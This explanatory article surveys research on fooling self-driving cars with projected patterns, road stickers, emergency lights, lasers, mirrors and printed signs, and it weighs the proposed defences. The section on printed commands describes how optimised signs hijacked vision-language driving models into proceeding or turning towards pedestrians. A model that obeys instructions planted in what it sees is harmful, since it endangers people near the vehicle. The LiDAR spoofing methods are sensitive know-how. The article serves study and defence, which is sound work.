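The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. A pattern that lasted half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used automated driving framework. The attack also worked in a simulator at up to 40 km/h.

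Sudden braking mainly endangers the traffic behind. An obstacle that seems 20 metres too far away could be worse, since the car might brake too late. The published summary reports braking when an obstacle seemed closer than it was, but no collision caused by one that seemed farther away.

This is stronger physical evidence than earlier work offered. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) noted that simply repeated textures misled stereo software in digital images but worked poorly in physical tests, so they had to refine the design. But Bhupathiraju's team tested separate cameras and research software, and nobody seems to have shown the effect on a production car.

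Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same errors without an attacker. Fixing the problem is therefore worthwhile even for a company that considers sabotage unlikely.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences didn't work, and propose a new one based on the similarity scores that matching software already calculates. Stripes produce several scores that are nearly as good as the best one, whereas an ordinary object should produce a single score that is clearly best. The software can detect that ambiguity and suppress the false depth. For neural networks, the team changed the models themselves to respond differently to repeated patterns, rather than just training them on more examples.

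When the software rejects a match, the car still needs a safe rule for that patch of the image. Treating the patch as empty road could be worse than the original error, because there may be a lorry there. The car should briefly keep using the last reliable distance measurement, use the unstriped parts of the vehicle to measure distance, or slow down until another measurement agrees.

### False lane markings

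Cameras also have to find lanes, which are marked only by paint. In 2019 researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed three small stickers on a road, and Autopilot steered a Tesla Model S into the lane for oncoming traffic. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) also describes steering the car with a wireless gamepad, which, unlike the sticker attack, required breaking into the car's software. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* blurs this distinction by attributing the wrong-lane trick to a firmware flaw.

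The lab first found that Autopilot coped well with poor lane markings. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* suggests that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines, and reports that this tolerance made it more sensitive to false ones. Software that can infer a lane from a few worn dashes may also infer one from three stickers. If Tesla made the software stricter, the car would more often miss real lanes on badly maintained roads.

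Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings, and The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* reports that the company expected drivers to step in when Autopilot erred. A robotaxi has no driver to intervene, but its stored map would help a great deal. Lanes seldom move overnight, and a line that leads into oncoming traffic contradicts both the map and the direction of other cars. The map would help less at road works, where crews often paint temporary lines across the old ones.

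### Flashing lights that hide a car

Bright light can disrupt detection without forming an image. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated this because Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. They fitted emergency lights to ordinary cars, filmed them with cameras from seven driver assistance systems, including the one in a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran four public detectors on the footage.

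With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Tesla's footage showed a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rhythm that a light sensor in the laboratory measured in the lamps. Confidence fell below 0.4 at times on three of the detectors, and in one pair of frames it dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. Light scattered inside the lens and changed the colours of the whole vehicle in the image.

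The effect was strongest in the dark. In bright daylight one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95, compared with 0.59 at night. Blue lamps hardly affected that detector, but a red and blue set lowered its confidence to below 0.4 in a fifth of frames.

Three tracking programs failed to make up for the lost detections, which is surprising because each flash lasts less than a second and trackers are designed to bridge such gaps. However, Feldman and colleagues measured the confidence scores in a recorded video and did not test whether a planner would have ignored the vehicle and kept driving.

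The study also can't explain the 16 crashes. The team had no access to Tesla's detector or the crash footage, and couldn't establish why the cars' radar hadn't prevented the collisions. Earlier investigations had identified distracted drivers as a primary cause. An attacker could use the same lights to hide a vehicle deliberately, but nobody has reported such an attack.

The proposed fix, Caracetamol, removes the flare from each frame and passes the result to a copy of the detector trained on night scenes with added emergency lights. The original detector still runs on the untouched frame, so the car keeps anything it would have found without the fix. Average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71 on one detector and from 0.63 to 0.81 on another. On the second, retraining alone reached 0.80, so removing the flare added almost nothing. A third detector improved only from 0.49 to 0.56.

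A related defence detects lasers shone into a camera. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes fixed laser patterns that reduce a camera's accuracy without constant adjustment. It also describes a detector, run on a small computer, that recognised these patterns with over 90% accuracy. The detector could be useful as a warning, but at 30 frames a second, even a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt the car about once every three seconds, so the car would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

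NHTSA told Feldman and colleagues that it knew of driver assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency lights. Tesla thanked the researchers but said adversarial changes to the environment fell outside its reward scheme for reporting software flaws. Police cars and ambulances use emergency lights every night, so Tesla would need to deal with the problem even if no attacker exploited it.

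## Written instructions that a driving model obeys

The altered signs, projections and striped patterns all gave a car's software a false idea of the scene. A vision-language model can read a sign correctly and still go wrong, because it may do what the sign says. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins (2025) demonstrated this with printed commands, such as an order to proceed. The title is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", and embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

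### Prompt injection

A language model works from a prompt, the text that a user or developer gives it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise an email, and the email contains a line telling the reader to forward the user's contacts. The program passes the request and the email to the model as one sequence of text. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks the request as an instruction and the email as material to summarise, so the model may obey the line in the email. This is called prompt injection, and security researchers call it indirect when the attacker leaves the text somewhere for the model to find.

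A vision-language model opens the same route through a camera. In simplified form, it computes

*y* = *L*(*V*(*I*), *T*(*p*)),

where *I* is the camera image and *p* is the developer's prompt. *V* and *T* turn these into numbers of the same kind, and the language model *L* processes them together to produce the answer *y*. By the time the words on a sign reach *L*, they are in much the same form as the developer's own words. The pixels carry no record of who put up the sign, as Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out.

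The developer can't tell the model to ignore all writing in the street, because road signs are legitimate instructions even though they come from strangers. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with three signs that all read "TURN RIGHT". One directs the car around a roadblock, another is irrelevant to its journey, and an attacker put up the third to send the car off a cliff.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* calls the work the first academic study of such attacks on embodied AI. An earlier method, SceneTAP, also put misleading text into real scenes, but it was meant more to change a model's description of the scene than a machine's actions.

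### Choosing the words and their appearance

A plain written order often fails. In one of Burbano's examples, GPT-4o correctly kept a car stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with a one-word order to proceed, but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours.

The team therefore automated the search for an effective sign. The attacker doesn't know exactly where the car will be, so the sign has to work in as many pictures of the scene as possible. In the first stage, a second language model suggests short phrases. A program pastes each phrase in plain lettering into several photographs, tests them on the target model and sends the results back to the second model to improve its next suggestion. This produces a shortlist of phrases.

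In the second stage, the program varies the phrase and the colours together. It tries a broad range of combinations, keeps the ones that fool the target in the most photographs, and focuses later attempts on similar ones.

Unlike most of the sticker attacks, this is a black-box method, but the attacker still needs to query the target, or a copy of it, many times and to know the developer's prompt. Burbano and colleagues argue that such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation, which is more plausible for a public model than for one inside a robotaxi.

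Both stages helped. When the aim was to make the car proceed, the full method succeeded on GPT-4o 84% of the time, compared with 66% with plain colours and 58% with optimised colours but a random phrase from the shortlist. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's two leaders, told his university that the team doesn't yet understand why appearance matters so much.

### Tests on street photographs

The driving tests used DriveLM, a research system in which a vision-language model answers a chain of questions about the views from six cameras. The last answer is an action, such as braking or turning left. The team digitally inserted signs into real street photographs and counted an attack as successful when the model chose the action the attacker wanted. The success rates are therefore based on answers about still images, not on drives or crashes.

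Burbano and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. On the photographs used to design the signs, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL. The next table gives the results for photographs not used to design the signs and for two drone tasks from the same study.

| Task | Model | Attacker's answer, no sign | Attacker's answer, with sign |
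|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
| Drone looking for a police car | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL's driving result is weak evidence that the attack works. The model chose the attacker's action a third of the time with no sign present, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. The team's reported margins around the two averages overlap. GPT-4o hardly ever chose the attacker's action without the sign, so the sign accounts for nearly all of its 82% rate. Burbano and colleagues say that GPT-4o, the more capable model, was easier to hijack because it reads better.

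The study used over a hundred images in total but doesn't report how many were in each test, so its rates aren't precise to a decimal place. When the team added artificial rain to the drone pictures, InternVL's rates rose by about ten percentage points on both tasks. Rain shouldn't make a sign more persuasive, so differences of that size may be noise. The university quotes 95.5% for the drone search, but the highest figure in the paper's tables is 92.5%.

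Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish also made the model choose a left turn in the published examples. An attacker could therefore use a language that few passers-by can read, although these examples don't establish a success rate. In another example, GPT-4o chose to stop at a junction with a real stop sign, but chose to turn left after the team added its own sign.

### Turning towards pedestrians

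In the clearest driving example, people are on a crossing in front of the car. Without the attacker's sign, GPT-4o's answer was to stop, in order to obey the traffic signal and avoid a possible collision with pedestrians or other vehicles. With a sign ordering a left turn, the answer changed to turning left, even though the pedestrians made this unsafe. Its answers to DriveLM's other questions still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals.

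Its written explanation for turning was that the traffic signal and road markings indicated a left turn. The model may have mistaken the sign for an official signal, in which case its perception was deceived. But a model's written explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer, so it may instead have recognised an ordinary sign, obeyed it and then generated a more acceptable reason. In that case it identified the objects correctly but made the wrong decision, like the planner that stopped for boxes beside the road.

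Either way, the sign alone should not have been enough to justify turning. A driver with a genuine green arrow still has to wait for people on the crossing. The model's own answers already contained evidence against turning, but DriveLM did not strictly require the final action to be consistent with them.

### A model car in a corridor

The team also printed its signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second robotic car blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The sign, placed either on the second car or beside the route, told the first car to keep going.

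GPT-4o gave the command to proceed 87.8% of the time with the sign on the second car and 92.5% with the sign beside the route, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. These rates appear to count photographs from the car's camera rather than collisions. Because the photographs varied in lighting and position, they are better evidence that a printed sign can work than digitally edited images would be.

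GPT-4o's explanation was more revealing here than in the street example, because it included the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, then used the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

Even so, the experiments give little evidence of how often a sign would make a robotaxi crash. A moving car gets new images many times a second and could brake after one bad decision. In a drone simulation where each decision affected the next view, the drone landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs, which suggests that the effect can persist. But a drone choosing between two roofs has a simpler task than a car in traffic. The study didn't test a commercial robotaxi, and both models were general-purpose, with no special training for driving.

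DriveLM may also be easier to hijack because the model has to answer an open question about what the vehicle should do, whereas a robotaxi already has a destination and a route. Chang and colleagues gave their models a user instruction that competed with the misleading text. In an image-editing test, plain misleading text diverted GPT-4o only 7.8% of the time, though more forceful wording raised this to 28.7%. Editing a photograph is very different from driving, but the result suggests that a car with a firm route might resist some signs that DriveLM followed.

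### Language models in cars in 2026

Some commercial systems now use language models, but not all of them let the model choose the car's path. Waymo's vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, passes its output to another component, the World Decoder, which generates the path from that output and the combined sensor data. A Waymo slide lists text among the vision-language model's outputs. The cars run smaller models with the same structure.

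Waymo's language model therefore influences the driving but doesn't control it alone. In the company's example of a vehicle on fire, the model can prompt the car to turn round even when the lane is clear. A misleading sign might have the same effect, although the decoder's other inputs could outweigh it. Waymo hasn't published a test of this.

Nvidia gives its language-based model, Alpamayo, more direct control. It is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which produces a driving path as well as text. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January that Alpamayo operates the steering, brakes and accelerator and reasons about what it is about to do. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which is level 2, was due to be the first car to use it. Nvidia says the CLA also has a conventional safety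 system running in parallel.

Other companies can give Alpamayo a smaller role. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that a newer version can pass its proposed path and reasoning to a separate planner. NVIDIA has also released an earlier version for anyone to download, partly so that developers can train smaller models from it. This helps researchers, but it also lets attackers practise on the model. It is unknown how well a sign designed using the public model would work on the smaller model in a car.

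Companies are planning driverless services that use such models. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt will use Nvidia's Alpamayo software in at least 25,000 cars in Europe. The first cars will collect data in Madrid in 2027, initially without passengers. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker developing a second-generation VLA, plans to demonstrate driverless robotaxis by the end of 2026, according to ifanr's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026). The label VLA doesn't show how much a car relies on written language, because a model can start out as a language model and later produce paths without writing anything.

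### Filtering the text

The simplest defence is to remove all writing from an image before the model processes it. Chang and colleagues tried something close to this on GPT-4o in the image-editing task. Their filter treated every embedded instruction as an attack, and cut the success rate of misleading text to zero. It also cut the model's response rate to helpful text, such as a copyright warning, from 56% to zero. A car with this filter would ignore "Road closed" signs as well as CHAI attacks.

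A selective filter removes only suspicious text. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) reports that masking high-risk text disrupted attacks on wearable devices, whose models have the same problem as a car's. But a filter may not be able to distinguish "turn left" on an attacker's poster from "turn left" on a diversion sign.

Some new defences against prompt injection don't cover signs. *Render Before Reading* (2026) turns untrusted documents into images because models follow instructions less readily in images than in ordinary text, but this can't help when the attack is already an image. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that cleaning up the text input protected driving models against corrupted wording, but did not address attacks through the camera.

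### Treating the text as information

A better-trained model could read a sign, treat it as a claim about the road and weigh it against the rest of the scene. Burbano and colleagues suggest training models to resist such commands but leave this to later work. A model that is too resistant may also ignore helpful text. When Chang and colleagues compared seven models, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the helpful text.

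Chang's team got better results by splitting the work into three calls to the model. The first only lists the text and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and decides whether they are helpful or misleading. The third plans the action, following helpful text and ignoring the rest. In the image-editing test, this reduced the success rate of plain misleading text on GPT-4o from 7.8% to 1.1%, while the response to helpful text rose from 56% to 99%.

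The second step is essential. When the team used only the first, misleading text succeeded against Google's Gemini 36% of the time, compared with 5.5% with no defence. Copying the words out of the picture turns the sign into ordinary text, which the model follows more readily.

For driving, the team published only two examples, both on edited street photographs. The unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and drove on past a "Road closed" sign, while the three-step version handled both correctly. Two examples are too few to show how reliable the defence would be on the road. The defence also needs three model calls in a row instead of one. If each call took a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel an extra 28 metres before the model reached a decision. An attacker could also write a sign aimed at the judge, for example by imitating the wording of an official notice.

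Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication can solve the problem on public streets, because it needs a known list of people allowed to give orders. Their university says the group will still explore it. As with officers' hand signals, authentication might work for orders to drive against a red light, but it can't cover every handwritten warning about a flooded road.

### A separate layer with a veto

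A separate safety layer, like the one that checks each path in a Waymo, doesn't have to decide whether a sign is genuine. In its simplest form, it rejects a path if the sensors detect a person on it closer than

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. A car turning at 20 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, would need about 3.7 metres. A real layer would also predict where people are about to walk. No wording on a sign enters this calculation.

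In the left-turn example, such a layer would detect the pedestrians on the crossing and make the car brake. If a sign led the model to choose a dangerous path on 82% of approaches, and the layer missed 1% of dangerous paths for unrelated reasons, the car would follow a dangerous path on about 0.8% of approaches. DriveLM had no such layer in Burbano's tests, so the 82% measures how often the model made a bad choice, not how often a car with that layer would act on it.

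This only works if the layer is independent of the language model. If the layer relied on the model's judgement that the road was clear, one sign could defeat both. Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as separate, but it also says the World Decoder produces signals for checking paths, and the language model feeds that decoder. How much the layer relies on those signals isn't public. NVIDIA describes a safety-certified perception and planning system alongside Alpamayo, and Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" as another part of the design. These arrangements are sensible, but the descriptions are the company's own and don't include results against misleading signs. Chang's 2026 tests covered filters and judges, but not a veto of this kind.

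As with a fake stop sign, a veto can't catch an order that is safe to follow, such as one to turn down an empty side street or to pull over and wait. The stored map is little help, as with any new sign.

Limiting what text can change would help with the worst cases. A sign could make the car more cautious, by adding a closure or a reason to stop, but it could never cancel a hazard the sensors had detected. A sign reading "Proceed" would then have no effect while another vehicle blocked the way. An attacker could still stop the car with a printed sign, and remote staff would have to work out whether the order was real.

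## Laser signals and mirrors that add or erase objects in LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance, so printed commands have no effect on it. Researchers have instead used lasers and mirrors to make it report a nonexistent car or miss a real one. Most of these researchers counted data points or detections, and the early tests used sensors that were stationary or moving slowly.

### How an echo becomes a point

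A LiDAR pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance is half the delay times the speed of light:

*d* = *ct*/2

An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means that the object is 30 metres away, and each extra nanosecond adds 15 centimetres.

A basic LiDAR sensor can't distinguish its own laser light from someone else's. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 15 metres away in whatever direction it was measuring. By changing the delay, the attacker can move this false point nearer or further along that line, but not sideways.

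### Invented vehicles

In 2015 researchers sent a LiDAR's own pulses back to it, but this could only create points further away than their device. A later team predicted when the sensor would fire next, so it could also place points closer.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Apollo detect a nonexistent obstacle about five metres ahead. In bench tests, their laser could add points to a Velodyne sensor's data only across a strip 8 degrees wide. Simple patterns such as a fake wall did not register as obstacles. The team then used the detector's internal parameters to compute better patterns, which raised the success rate to about 75% when modelled false points were added to recorded data. In Apollo's simulator, a false vehicle made a moving car brake hard and kept another, stopped at a red light, from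 moving off.

As few as 60 points could fool the detector into reporting a vehicle close in front of the sensor, although a real vehicle there returns about 2,000. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced this to how detectors treat hidden cars. A car behind another car returns few points, so a detector has to accept sparse patterns as cars. But the detectors also accepted them directly in front of the sensor, where nothing could have hidden the rest of the car.

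Sun's team copied the sparse LiDAR patterns of partly hidden cars and placed them in front of the self-driving car. With 60 points, this fooled three types of detector about 80% of the time, without knowledge of their parameters. The team again measured detections, using about 15,000 recorded scenes. A bench test showed only that their laser could reliably add as many as 200 points.

The flaw also suggested a defence. A solid car blocks laser pulses, so few should reach the road behind it. Sun's team wrote a program, CARLO, that rejects any detected vehicle that lets most pulses through. CARLO cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%, and a redesigned detector cut it to 2.3%.

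### Erased obstacles

A false pulse can also remove a real object from the LiDAR's data. LiDARs commonly keep only the strongest echo from each pulse, and the sensor or the driving software discards points that seem too close to be reliable. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, exploited both rules with a bright pulse timed to look like an object right in front of the sensor. The sensor kept the false echo instead of the real one, and the filter then discarded the false echo as too close, so neither reached the object detector.

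The team tested this on a stationary sensor, indoors and outdoors, and then on a moving robot and a car. With the car at 5 km/h, the attack had a 92.7% success rate at removing 90% of the target's points. That test didn't measure how a self-driving car would respond to the missing points. The team showed collisions with a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle in a simulator that assumed the attack worked perfectly.

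CARLO did not stop the attack, presumably because it checks only vehicles that the detector has reported. Cao and colleagues proposed two other checks. One looks for false shadows. A real object leaves an empty area behind it, so an empty area with nothing in front suggests that an object has been erased. This check caught 91.2% of attacks but raised an alarm in 17.5% of normal cases, which is far too often for a car on the road. The other check uses the horizontal angles of the points. It caught every attack, with false alarms in only 0.02% of cases. If each case is one frame and the sensor produces ten frames a second, that is still a false alarm about every eight minutes.

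### Random timing and fingerprinting

Nearly all the early work used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine LiDAR models. With a better laser, they added more than 6,000 points to the VLP-16, enough to draw a complete car or person. An attacker with that laser would no longer need the sparse patterns that CARLO was designed to catch.

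Of the seven sensors in their main tests, however, only the VLP-16 let them choose the shape of the false points. The other older sensor fired two pulses at once, so false points always came in pairs. The five newer ones had random pulse timing or pulse fingerprinting, which manufacturers added to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other.

Random pulse timing varies the gap between pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the sensor will fire. If the attacker's guess is wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the false point lands 15 metres from its target. Each point has a different error, so the shape of a fake car breaks up.

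Pulse fingerprinting helps the sensor recognise its own light. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but the sensor that Sato's team examined sends two pulses for each measurement. It probably varies the gap between them and accepts only echoes with the same gap.

Neither feature protects fully against false objects. The team applied its measured timing errors to 15 modelled scenes. Random timing cut the attack's average success rate against Apollo's detector from 88% to 10%, but a detector trained on the public dataset nuScenes still reported a vehicle every time. Because that detector could recognise a car from only ten points, it was easy to fool with false points, though objects were harder to hide from it. Fingerprinting let about 100 false points through by chance, which was usually enough for a detection.

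The 2023 erasing method needs precise timing, so it failed on all the newer sensors. Sato's team replaced it with pulses frequent enough that at least one would arrive during every measurement. Randomizing the sensor's timing can't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to know when the sensor fires. The sensor records each real point at a random distance, leaving noise in place of the object. In an outdoor test with a stationary sensor, five real cars disappeared from Apollo's detections for more than ten seconds.

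The team then simulated Apollo driving at 40 km/h towards a stopped car. When the erasing began at least 18 metres away, Apollo crashed in all ten trials with each of three sensors, including one with random timing. It never crashed with the fingerprinted sensor, because the flood removed too few points to hide the stopped car for long. In Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, Sato says attackers can inject a chosen pattern only on first-generation sensors.

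| Attack | Random pulse timing | Pulse fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an object of a chosen shape | Breaks up the shape, but some detectors still report a vehicle | Blocks most points, but about 100 can be enough |
| Erasing with precisely timed pulses | Stops it | Stops it |
| Erasing with a flood of pulses | Makes it less reliable, but simulated cars still crashed | Prevented every simulated crash in the 2024 study |

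A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but eye safety limits how much light a sensor may emit. If a sensor splits each measurement into *N* pulses, each pulse gets 1/*N* of the power and the range falls to roughly 1/√*N* of the original. With four pulses, a 200-metre range would fall to about 100 metres. Random timing doesn't reduce range, so Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs.

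### Aiming at a moving car

An attacker also has to keep the laser on a small sensor while the car is moving. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malware hidden inside the LiDAR, argues that laser attacks are hard to sustain against moving vehicles because they need precise aim, exact timing and continuous contact. The flood attack weakens the argument about timing. Aiming is still difficult, since at 100 metres a one-degree error misses by 1.7 metres.

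In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this objection. Their device located the sensor by its infrared light and turned automatically to follow it. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The roadside device began its attack from about 110 metres away.

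The team measured whether a detector could still find the pedestrian in the LiDAR data during the attack. When the sensor used random timing and the car was travelling at 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian 96% of the time at 20 to 30 metres and 100% of the time at 30 to 70 metres. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, and 89% of the time at 40 to 50 metres.

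A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so a pedestrian who reappears at that distance has done so too late. At that speed, the car covers the stretch from 70 to 20 metres in three seconds, so the "continuous contact" in the objection can be quite brief.

Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective, possibly because the device barely has to turn to follow a car driving almost straight at it. A car crossing in front of the device or going round a bend would be harder to follow. The device could turn only horizontally, and the team assumed a flat, straight road and a known sensor height.

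They also adapted the flood attack to fingerprinted sensors, using some knowledge of how each sensor scans. On a bench, the new version removed at least 96% of the points in the target area on two such sensors, while the ordinary flood removed about 20% at best. The road test on one of them, at 60 km/h, was less convincing:

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed during attack | Missed without attack |
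|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |

The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, where braking becomes urgent, the detector did no worse under attack than without it. The team blames the drop in success on its device sometimes failing to receive the sensor's light, and expects better equipment to fix this. But the detector missed the pedestrian so often even without the attack that this test is weak evidence of how well the attack works at close range.

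In separate tests, the driving software Autoware controlled a small vehicle with an older LiDAR. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. When the attack erased the car from the LiDAR data, the vehicle drove into it at 5 km/h. A fake wall made the vehicle brake from 15 km/h to a stop and wait until the attack ended. These tests show that false laser light can lead to a wrong driving decision, though they were done only at low speed.

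The 2025 study answers most of the aiming objection for a straight, flat road, but it doesn't show that a laser could make a commercial robotaxi crash. The car in the 60 km/h tests had a human driver, and the self-driving vehicle relied on LiDAR alone to detect obstacles. Waymo's LiDARs are not on sale, so the team could not test them, and nobody outside the company knows what protections they have.

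A Waymo also carries four LiDARs, while the device could track only one. Sato and colleagues reply that an attacker could use several devices, and that each part of the scene may be covered by only one LiDAR. That is plausible but untested. They also admit that their device is expensive, so someone who just wants to stop a car would probably use a traffic cone instead.

### Noticing that something is wrong

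The flood attack is easy to spot in the data because it turns part of the scene into random noise. The 2025 study suggests measuring this randomness and slowing the car when it rises. Heavy rain and spray can also scatter points, so the check would need testing in bad weather before a company relied on it. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers both such attacks and their detection.

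As with a rejected stereo match, the car should not treat the noisy part of the road as empty. It could slow down and rely more on its other sensors, although some attacks try to defeat camera and LiDAR together. An attacker could still delay the car, but would find it harder to make the car hit someone.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) presents a method for recovering the scene lost to jamming. The paper argues that this is impossible from the finished points, which are almost pure noise, so its method uses the full record of returning light before the sensor reduces it to points. *ATLAS* (2026) offers a way to test LiDAR perception against simulated attacks that add or remove points over a sequence of frames. Testing over a sequence is useful because a false object that jumps about should be easier to reject over several frames than in one.

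### Mirrors

A mirror can create false points without a laser. When a LiDAR pulse hits a mirror, it may bounce off to another surface and return by the same route. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it places the point behind the mirror at a distance of

*d* = *a* + *b*,

where *a* is the distance from the sensor to the mirror and *b* the distance from the mirror to the other surface. With a mirror 10 metres away and a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the sensor reports something 15 metres ahead, where there may be only empty road. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it, so that no echo returns from the object's position.

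*Seeing is Deceiving* tested both effects on a real vehicle running Autoware, which treated the false points as real. A simulator allowed a wider range of situations to be tested safely. The study is good evidence that a mirror can affect a complete driving system, but the mirror must be placed and angled correctly, and a moving car soon passes out of the area where the reflection works.

Random timing and fingerprinting don't protect against mirrors, because the returning light is the sensor's own. The delay is also correct for the path the light took, and the only error is assuming that the path was straight. Shop windows and polished lorries can cause the same error by accident. *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a software fix that removes the phantom points one by one, so it wouldn't require a new sensor.

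Mirrors can also mislead a car about its own position. Many systems estimate how far they have moved by matching each LiDAR scan with earlier scans or a map. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), a mirror swinging from side to side disrupted this matching by creating false points. The position error reached 6 metres on the same model of fingerprinted sensor used in the 2025 road test, which would put a car in the wrong lane on an ordinary street.

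Lasers can also disrupt a car's estimate of its position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) did this with moving patterns of false points, even on city streets, where the many real buildings and kerbs had often made earlier attacks fail. The paper's defence compares the LiDAR's estimate with that of the car's inertial unit, which doesn't depend on light from outside. If the LiDAR estimate suddenly jumps sideways and the inertial estimate doesn't, the car can reject the jump. This check might also catch the error from a swinging mirror, but a slow drift would be harder to detect because inertial estimates also drift over time.

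## Cross-checking between sensors

A laser that erases a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR data usually leaves the pedestrian visible in its camera images, and a projected phantom has no solid shape for LiDAR to measure. A car that compares its sensors can therefore catch many of these tricks. Engineers developed sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is around the car, mainly to cope with darkness, glare and rain. Since 2020 researchers have also tested it as a defence against deception. It stops crude attacks well but has done badly against attacks designed to get round it.

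### What the software combines

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their finished lists of objects. If the camera's detector reports a cyclist and the LiDAR's reports something of the right size in the same direction, the software merges the two entries. Apollo and Autoware work this way, using hand-written rules to match detections and decide which sensor takes priority. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that developers like this design because they can trace mistakes, add safety rules and replace one detector without changing the other.

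In early fusion, the software combines the sensor data before detecting any objects. For example, it can calculate which camera pixel each LiDAR point corresponds to and attach that pixel's visual features to the point. A single detector then searches the combined data for objects.

Feature-level fusion comes between the two. Neural networks turn each sensor's data into patterns, and the software combines those patterns before it produces a list of objects. Some newer models place the patterns on a shared grid of the scene from above. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* calls this bird's-eye view a critical component of driving systems and gives a preliminary analysis of attacks on it through cameras and LiDAR.

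The sensors can also work in sequence. The camera's detector draws a box around a car, and the LiDAR software then searches only the space behind that box.

With late fusion, an engineer can look up the rule that settles a disagreement between sensors. A neural network that combines raw data or features has no such rule and instead learns how much weight to give each sensor from its training data, which ordinarily contains few deliberate deceptions.

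### What happens when the sensors disagree

Suppose an attacker can fool the camera with probability 0.3 and the LiDAR with probability 0.2, and that success against one has no effect on success against the other. The result then depends on when the car brakes:

| The car brakes if | Hiding a real object succeeds | Inventing an object succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an object | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% |
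| Both sensors report an object | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |

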